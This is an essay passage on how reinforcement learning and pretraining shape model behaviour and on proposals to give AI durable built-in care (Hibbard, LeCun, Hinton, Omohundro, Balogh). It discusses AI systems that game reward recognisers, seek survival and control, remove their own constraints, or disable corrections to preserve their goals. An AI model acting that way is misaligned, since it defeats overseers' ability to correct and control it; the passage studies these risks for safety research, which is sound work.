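These runs may have been too short or given too little feedback. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language based on a puzzle game about sorting robots, so it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion weights, solved none of the test problems in 128 tries. It did not improve with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct programs, because it never wrote one and so never received a reward.

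For about 100 steps, the researchers then gave the model partial credit for each test its program passed. Partial credit alone stopped helping while fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct, but it made occasional full success possible. They then went back to rewarding only full success. Very little changed for about 450 steps, or about 346,000 attempts at the standard setting of 768 programs per step. Then accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

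This result refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can only repeat what a model already does at a measurable rate. The model may still have written correct programs very rarely before this training. If it wrote one in 100,000 attempts, 128 tries at each of 100 test problems would probably turn up none. The partial credit mattered because it rewarded progress toward correct programs, which the model would otherwise almost never have written. Models trained in this way handled harder versions and combinations of familiar problems, but remained weak on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

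*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports a similar gain. After reinforcement learning on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B produced solutions in 16 tries that it had rarely produced in 1,024 tries before. The paper also reports that such strategies emerged only if pretraining had organised simple skills into procedures that reinforcement learning could then shorten. The rewards taught the model to combine skills that it already had by default.

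Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They first compared a small pretrained network that recognises handwritten digits with the same network started from random numbers, a comparison that is missing for AlphaGo. The most common digit appeared about 16 times as often in pretraining as the rarest. During reinforcement learning, the pretrained network's share of images it could get right within several tries shrank, while the other network's did not. The network took longer to learn the rare digits when its pretraining was more lopsided.

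They then trained a 3-billion-weight language model for 512 steps on mathematics problems of different difficulty. The table gives the share of problems in each of three test sets that it solved within 128 tries.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
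| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems preserved or slightly increased the model's range, while training on easy ones narrowed it. When Nguyen and colleagues continued training on hard problems to 2,048 steps, the model kept learning to solve problems it previously couldn't, but it forgot easier ones and its overall score fell. This forgetting hides the gain on familiar mathematics, but on an unfamiliar puzzle like Sun's, the starting model has almost nothing to forget, so only the gain appears. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also describes some unsolvable problems becoming solvable as the model loses the ability to solve others.

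This account fits most of the evidence, though the table's gains of about one percentage point or less could easily be noise. The disputed experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, so they don't establish a limit for larger models trained for longer.

### Why learning from rewards forgets less

Reinforcement learning usually disturbs a model's other abilities less than fine-tuning on examples does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with each method, then tested general abilities such as common sense and programming. Reinforcement learning hardly changed these scores as the model improved at its new task, even though the rewards contained no penalty for leaving the default. Fine-tuning on examples brought similar improvements but caused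 substantial forgetting.

A task often has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the model's original behaviour. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%, and only A and B are correct. Rewarding correct answers removes C. The nearest policy that is always correct keeps A and B in their old proportions, at 75% and 25%, and its KL divergence from the original policy is log(1/0.8), or 0.22. If a teacher's examples contain only B, fine-tuning on them moves the model towards always answering B. That policy is also always correct, but its divergence is log(1/0.2), or 1.61.

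Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at whichever of the best policies is closest to the model's default. They also found that the further a model moved from its default on the new task, the more it tended to forget on other tasks. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Fine-tuning the image network on correct examples chosen to be as close as possible to its default caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So closeness to the default seems to affect forgetting more than the training method does.

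Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four models of between 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They trained each on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic, and measured how much performance fell on the other tasks and on two safety tests. Reinforcement learning again caused little forgetting, and removing its KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models on following instructions. Learning from its own current answers protected the model. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused forgetting, but generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially.

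*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) attributes the reduced forgetting to a different mechanism, learning from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by removing the wrong answers from training, and the model forgot no more than it did with them included.

Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement learning changes a network's weights. Nguyen and colleagues found that it left roughly half to four fifths of them unchanged, which they see as a sign that the model stays close to its pretraining. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a similar pattern, but it disappeared when they stored the weights with more decimal places, because the low-precision format had been rounding small changes away. The model performed just as well in the more precise format.

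None of this protects a behaviour that lowers reward. The pull only affects the choice between policies that earn the same reward, which is why A survives in the example and C does not. If breaking a rule earned more reward than keeping it, the rule would not survive either.

### Changing what the model reads first

If the effects of early training persist, developers could use it to instil good conduct. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They removed most discussion of AI from the training text for some models. For others, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then asked each base model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands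 of scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Change to the pretraining text | Scenarios the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models were then trained further on the same data, about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with unchanged pretraining chose the bad action in 34% of the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI.

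A difference of 25 points is large, but little of the later training worked against the default. Its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or offensive requests, whereas the scenarios were about deception, seeking power and avoiding shutdown. The simulated forager also kept part of its default because it lacked relevant experience. Tice and colleagues did not include reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and they trained only one model of each kind.

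Two further results count against a simple rule that whatever comes first lasts longest. After the later training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI behaved better than the model trained on unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The good documents also worked nearly as well when they were added only in the last 1% of base-model training, with a final rate of 15.2% compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Material in ordinary documents may last because of how the model learns it rather than because it came early.

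*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested persistence more directly with two versions of Qwen3-32B. Both had learned a developer's intended behaviour from examples, but one had first gone through *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, on material about that behaviour. The researchers then trained both further on harmless, unrelated data. The midtrained version lost much less of the behaviour, although the experiment was run only once. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues, as showing that it is harder for later training to remove behaviour learned in pretraining than the reverse.

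### When reward favours breaking a rule

Good behaviour that a model learns late in training is more easily lost. Further fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), following Ji and colleagues, attributes this to the small amount of safety data compared with pretraining text.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tested a situation much like the wall robot's, in which reward favours breaking the rule. Small networks learned how to behave from humans, then trained in an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. At one learning rate, their probability of violating what they had learned rose from below 0.7% to 99.9% within 500 rounds. At all four learning rates tested, it passed 99% before the networks had met each situation more than five times. A network that kept rehearsing its earlier experience during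 the new training violated the rules at most 0.01% of the time. These networks are tiny next to a chatbot, so the speed is weak evidence about chatbots, but the rise in violations is what Welch predicted for a rule stored in changeable weights.

Askell and colleagues concede in Anthropic's constitution for Claude that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals. They promise to be open about mismatches, for example in system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. The admission is general enough to cover both rules that training never instilled properly and rules that later training with rewards wore away.

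This erosion doesn't contradict the evidence that pretraining persists, because it affects the rules a model learns after pretraining. The wall robot's programmer wanted its default, and learning threatened it. A chatbot's default is the set of habits it picked up from human text, which nobody chose, and it learns the developer's rules afterwards. Defaults can therefore be fragile if the word means those rules, but they are often durable if it means pretrained habits. That durability can be unwelcome. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* warns that a model that retains its early behaviour may also retain biases and unsafe abilities.

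The closest biological parallel is the mouse that learned to ignore a looming disc. A chatbot's rules may suppress habits from pretraining as the mouse's training suppressed its flight. The evidence for suppression is weaker in language models, because they changed only after training on new text, whereas the mice fled again without any new training. Ji's film-review models changed quickly, which is consistent with the old behaviour having only been suppressed, but models can also learn new behaviour quickly.

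## Proposals to give advanced AI built-in instincts

Further training can wear away a chatbot's safety rules. Some researchers want to give advanced AI something more durable, which they compare to animal instincts. Bill Hibbard proposed fixing both a reward and the program that detects when the machine has earned it. Yann LeCun would also fix limits on what the machine may do. Geoffrey Hinton wants AI to care about people as a mother cares about her baby, which would give it a goal rather than an action or a rule.

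### Hibbard's innate emotions

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, opposed fixed laws for intelligent machines. The best-known are those of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Hibbard (2002), in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, argued that any set of laws has ambiguities and conflicts, so an intelligent judge has to interpret it. He thought the laws would be no safeguard if the machine were the judge, and that the complexity of the cases would overwhelm human judges.

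He proposed fixing the reward in advance and letting the machine learn how to behave. Human happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had just done, and unhappiness would discourage it. The machine would get no reward for serving its own interests, but it would come to value some things, such as accurate predictions, because they helped it make people happy.

A reward of this kind needs a *recogniser*, a program that decides whether a face, voice or gesture belongs to a happy person. Hibbard proposed that fairly simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into far more intelligent machines as their innate emotions, comparable to human feelings about food, warmth and danger. Welch held that only very simple things can serve as fixed rewards, so Hibbard's plan went well beyond what he thought possible.

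Hibbard compared the machine's feelings to a mother's because he saw a danger in averaging people's happiness. If one person's happiness is 6 and another's is −4, the average is 1, and killing the unhappy person would raise it to 6. A mother values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard suggested weighting unhappiness more heavily than happiness and continuing to count people after their deaths at the lowest possible value. If that value is −10, killing the second person lowers the average from 1 to −2.

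### When a recogniser meets new cases

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that the recogniser would fail once the machine became powerful. In an email quoted in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), he objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy it. The machine would seem to work well until it could replace people with mannequins. In a later version of the objection, the machine fills the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces.

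Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, replied that telling two things apart is different from deciding whether they belong in the same category. Any intelligent machine could see that a smiley differs from a face, just as it could see that two photographs of the same face differ. But the images don't determine which of them should count as "happy".

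Training labels alone do not determine how a learning program will classify unlabelled cases. A black-and-white image of three by three dots can take 2⁹ = 512 forms, so there are 2⁵¹² ways to sort all the images into "happy" and "not happy". If a trainer labels 100 of them, 2⁴¹² ways of sorting the rest still agree with every label. Which of these the program learns depends on its built-in tendencies to generalise in one way or another. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger of unintended generalisation with a story, which he says may not be true, about an army neural network trained to detect camouflaged tanks. It passed its tests but failed in later use because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

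By then Hibbard had changed his proposal. In his 2004 paper, he wrote that it would be safer for machines to keep learning how to recognise people and their happiness, since the world would keep changing, especially under the influence of intelligent machines. One set of processes would learn this recognition and be rewarded when people agreed with it, while another would learn how to act, with people's happiness as the reward. In *Re: Two draft papers*, part of an email exchange with Yudkowsky, Hibbard (2006) rejected his earlier statement that recognition should be hard-wired, though he was not sure that hard-wiring would inevitably fail. He argued that people largely agree about what counts as human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if agreeing with people earned it reward.

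Yudkowsky answered that this only moves the difficulty from "happiness" to "agreement". The machine might manufacture things that its recogniser counts as people saying yes. Even a perfect recogniser of smiles would not be enough, because the machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard was right that a capable system can learn what people mean. A present-day chatbot could very probably tell a microscopic smiley from a happy person. But this ability helps only if the reward depends on it. A frozen recogniser would keep making the same mistakes, like the fixed gold detector in Welch's argument. If the recogniser keeps learning, it can correct its mistakes, but the machine then has a reason to influence what the recogniser learns.

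Hibbard (2014) later tried to deal with this second problem in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that people cannot write down their own values, citing experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two women from photographs. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had chosen it.

The book therefore proposes learning people's values statistically, in two stages. A first system observes people and builds a model of the world, but makes no plans and takes no actions. A second system uses the model to work out what people value, and acts on those values. It evaluates outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, which is meant to discourage it from manipulating people into wanting something easy to supply. Hibbard now wanted to hard-code a procedure for learning values instead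 of a recogniser.

### LeCun's hard-wired objectives

LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long described animals as driven by built-in objectives. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) wrote that objectives, or drives, govern the behaviour of animals and humans. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes his design for a machine of this kind, in which a module calculates an "intrinsic cost" and the machine acts to keep it low over the long run. Engineers can hard-wire drives into the module, so that a legged robot feels good when it stands up or has a full battery. Another suggested drive would motivate empathy by making the machine feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans. That drive needs the same kind of recogniser as Hibbard's first proposal.

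In August 2025 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described the approach again in response to Hinton. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wanted AI that could act only to achieve the objectives it was given, within strict guardrails. The main guardrails would be subservience to humans and empathy. He would also include many simple ones, such as "Don't run people over" and a rule against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

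A guardrail that strictly limits action works differently from a reward. Suppose a robot earns 8 points for the time it saves by swinging its arm. A 5-point penalty for swinging it near people would not stop the robot, because it would still gain 3 points. A strict limit rules out swinging the arm near people, however much time that would save.

Both the penalty and the limit depend on the robot detecting a person. If a learned vision system mistakes a crouching child for a box, the rule about people doesn't apply. Engineers can test a detector for people and collisions in many conditions, but it is much harder to say what a detector of empathy or subservience should detect. The simple guardrails therefore look more practical than the two LeCun considers most important.

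### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, simulated with Nowlan how learning can guide the evolution of inborn behaviour. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025, he said that intelligent AI would soon acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. ABC17 News reports that he did not expect companies to succeed in keeping AI submissive, because it would be much smarter than people and would find ways around their controls. LeCun, by contrast, lists subservience among his guardrails.

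Hinton knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. He concluded that "we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants" (*'They're going to be much smarter than us'*, Las Vegas Review-Journal). He also said of superintelligent AI mothers that "most of them won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", because they won't want people to die (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

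Hinton proposed a goal but no method for building it in. When asked in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really", according to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026). He kept making the proposal in 2026. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that when he made it at a New York summit, it set off a dispute among cognitive scientists. By October he sounded less confident. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, citing the news agency EFE, reports that he questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems able to surpass humans and change their own code.

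Some critics object to Hinton's comparison with mothers. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls it sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female. She also reports that the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton and called for "human-centred AI" that preserves people's dignity and agency. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* cites the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that the maternal instinct is largely a modern invention. If these critics are right, Hinton chose a poor example, but machines might still be capable of a stable concern for people.

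A more practical worry is that the AI might care for people in the wrong way, spoiling them and leaving them passive. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that good caregivers help someone become independent instead of aiming at a particular outcome. If the AI's care lasted, as Hinton claims it would, that would not prevent this harm and might make it worse.

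### Would a caring AI keep its care?

The best argument for Hinton's claim predates his proposal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro presented it in a March 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A system that is considering a change to its own goals has to judge the result by its current goals. An agent that loves books would not want to become one that burns them, because its current goals would make that future look terrible. Omohundro concluded that AI systems will want to preserve their goals.

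This protects a goal the system holds, but not a reflex. Suppose an AI can either help someone or ignore them and get on with its task. Helping gives the person a benefit of 1 and leaves the AI with a task score of 0.5. Ignoring them gives no benefit and a task score of 1. The table compares two AIs that would both help, but for different reasons. Its scores are based on each AI's present goal.

| | Goal: task score plus twice the person's benefit | Goal: task score alone, with a reflex that forces it to help |
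|---|---|---|
| Keeps its care or reflex | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Removes it, and so ignores the person | 1 | 1 |

The first AI has a strong reason to keep its care, while the second gains by removing its reflex. The difference does not depend on these numbers. An AI that keeps its goal can still carry out any plan the altered AI would choose, so changing the goal cannot give it a plan that is better by its present goal. A reflex, however, makes some plans impossible. Removing it leaves the AI with a plan at least as good as the best one it had before, and a better one if the reflex was blocking the best plan overall.

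Omohundro discussed an AI built to feel revulsion at the idea of changing its own code. He thought that the revulsion would become "a problem to solve". The AI might build another agent to do the forbidden work, or add a new layer of software and make its changes there, leaving the revulsion intact. Hibbard says more generally that an agent trying to maximise a goal within constraints will act to remove them.

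Whether Hinton is right depends on how the AI's care works. A mother may love her baby and also find its crying unbearable. If she only wanted the noise to stop, earplugs would be enough. Her love gives her a reason to reject them, and to avoid becoming someone who would use them. An AI rewarded for ending signs of distress could be more like a mother who only wants the noise to stop.

Omohundro describes three odd exceptions to his argument, in which a system would change its goals, such as by adding a desire for revenge to deter an attacker. More importantly, his argument concerns changes that the AI chooses, whereas the small networks in *Alignment by Socialization* lost their learned behaviour through training. In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro also describes such drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

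An AI may also have several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticises the related argument that almost any AI will try to preserve itself. Self-preservation may help with one goal without helping with all the AI's goals taken together. Similarly, an AI that cares about people only a little might go on caring about them and still sacrifice them to goals it values more.

An agent that preserves its goal is a problem if the goal is slightly wrong. Hibbard's book describes an agent with an approximate goal, which its designers intend it to improve as it learns. Future corrections may look like a loss by the standard of its current goal, so the agent might disable them. This would undermine Hibbard's plan to let recognition keep learning. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to construct goals that give an agent no incentive to preserve them, and considers how to avoid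 giving it an incentive to change them either. An AI with such goals would accept corrections, but its care would then depend on whoever sends them.

### A small test of learned care

Balogh tested a version of Hinton's proposal in a simulated world where a few people get thirsty. A "child" program can bring water, continue its own rewarded task, or replace poisoned water. It has to answer each request within two steps. A "mother" program supervises it at first and then leaves.

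Balogh's proposal has two fixed parts, a list of harms and a veto on actions. The list gives an outcome a grade of 1 if no harm occurs, 0.2 if someone's request goes unanswered and 0 if anyone gets poisoned water. From the list, the child learns to grade each action by the harm it makes unavoidable, and the veto removes any action graded below 0.5 if a better one is available. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Carrying on with the task does no immediate harm, but it gets a grade of 0.2 because it leaves too little time to replace the water and then serve it. The veto therefore allows only replacing the water.

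A softer method would multiply the value of each action by its grade. Suppose helping is worth 3 and has a grade of 1, while ignoring the person has a grade of 0.2. The child would then ignore them once its own task is worth more than 15. The veto has no such threshold. In the water experiments, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

The design partly guaranteed this success, because the veto is a separate controller that neither the child's learning nor its reward can change. Balogh has no general result on Hinton's claim that the child would choose to keep the mechanism. Omohundro's argument implies that a child that valued only its own task would have a reason to alter the veto if it could.

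### Does care need a body?

The philosopher Paul Thagard rejects the comparison between AI and mothers for a different reason. In Boran's summary, Thagard argues that human maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. A machine could at best simulate caring, and that would not guarantee how the machine will behave when its incentives change.

The best reply is that safety depends on the effects of the care rather than the mechanism behind it. A mother's hormones matter to her baby because they change what she notices, wants and does. If another mechanism had the same effects as reliably, the baby would be as safe. Balogh describes the care in the simulation as learned in origin and "instinct-like only in function". The reply requires only that similarity in function, and it leaves open whether the machine feels anything.

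The reply does not answer Thagard's worry about incentives. But chemistry does not guarantee care either, since some human parents neglect their children. Bodies may help in another way, because a mother cannot easily rewrite the parts of her brain and hormonal system that make her care, while an AI with access to its own code might be able to change what makes it care. This may be the important difference, and engineers would have to deliberately make an AI's care just as hard for it to change.

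### A learning brain with a fixed supervisor

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a model that divides the human brain into two subsystems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume, starts with no useful knowledge and learns within a lifetime. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits specified by genes. It supplies reflexes and rewards, and does its own simple processing of sights and sounds, as in the midbrain pathway that makes a mouse run from a looming disc.

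The steering subsystem can detect sugar on the tongue, but it cannot contain a rule about bakeries, because people have to learn what a bakery is. When a child eats a cake, the steering subsystem sends a reward, and the learning subsystem attaches value to what the child was thinking about just before. Later, the child finds the thought of visiting the bakery attractive in itself. The learning subsystem also learns to predict the steering subsystem's reactions, such as flinching or salivating, and the steering subsystem can use these predictions. An inborn reaction can thus become connected to a learned idea that the genes do not specify.

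On this account, fixed rewards shape desires without determining them. One child may come to love the bakery, while another with the same taste for sugar comes to love the grandmother who bakes. The difference depends on what each child was paying attention to when the reward came and what they already knew. Learned desires can also keep a person away from a reward. Hibbard gives the example of someone who considers taking an addictive drug but refuses, despite the powerful reward it would give, because addiction would damage the health, family and work they value now.

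An engineer who gave an AI a fixed reward for human happiness could not assume that it would learn to pursue human happiness. It might instead learn to pursue praise, smiling faces, or something else that usually came just before the reward. Ackley and Littman's creatures, which inherited their evaluation networks, had a much simpler version of this design, and evolution had many generations to eliminate bad combinations.

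A newborn opossum, after only 11 to 13 days in the womb, climbs into its mother's pouch and latches onto a teat. This looks too complicated for Byrnes's division, but he thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem could manage it alone, and points out that infant rats without a cortex appear to suckle normally. Genes might also set some starting values in the learning subsystem, so that from birth it could predict when to flinch, and then improve with experience. Byrnes doubts that human brains do this, but says it would not change his main conclusions, since learning would still provide almost all the information in the adult network.

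### Can genes specify values?

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner went further, arguing that genes cannot directly make people value or fear anything they have to learn to recognise, such as death. Each brain forms its own concept of death during life, in a pattern of connections that cannot be predicted from the genes. Genes therefore cannot specify a connection that triggers fear whenever the person thinks of dying. Turner compared this with the difficulty of finding the concept of a tree inside a trained neural network. In his view, genes can specify simple rewards and reflexes, and the rest has to come from learning.

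The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied later that year that human values are heritable. Studies of twins and adopted children find that genetic differences account for a substantial part of the differences between people in political attitudes, religiousness and many other traits. The simplest calculation compares identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of those that vary:

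heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If the scores of identical twins on some attitude correlate at 0.5 and those of fraternal twins at 0.3, the heritability is 0.4. Genetic differences would then account for 40% of the variation in that population, assuming that both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings. Miller thought such results were hard to reconcile with a theory in which people build their values from crude rewards and personal experience.

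Miller's evidence shows that genes affect adult values, but not how. If some children inherit a stronger reward from company, they may spend more time with other people and come to value loyalty more. Identical twins would then resemble each other in how much they value loyalty, even though no gene specifies it. A heritability of zero would not prove Turner right either, because heritability measures only how much genes contribute to differences between people. Genes give almost everyone two eyes, but the heritability of eye number is low because most differences come from accidents.

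Turner's argument about direct wiring is convincing, but genes can also act indirectly. In sexual imprinting in birds, for example, only the timing of the learning is inborn. Byrnes's predictors are another indirect mechanism, since they link an inborn reaction to a learned concept. If these mechanisms work reliably enough, people with different experiences can end up with similar values.

Unlike genes, engineers can also train a network first, then look for the concept they want and connect a reward to it. Hibbard's original plan was a version of this, because the recogniser would learn before anyone hard-wired it. But the concept may change or move as the network keeps learning, which would break the connection.

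Balogh ran a second experiment on this problem, using a program that prepares a response before saying it. Further training pushed a harmless and a harmful response closer together inside the network. After each proposed training step, the system tried to fit a new connection that still separated acceptable responses from harmful ones by a set margin, and it rejected the step if it could not. The protected networks completed all 270 conversations without a harmful word. But the method needs a list of the judgements to preserve, and it preserves them by blocking any learning that would make them impossible to recover.
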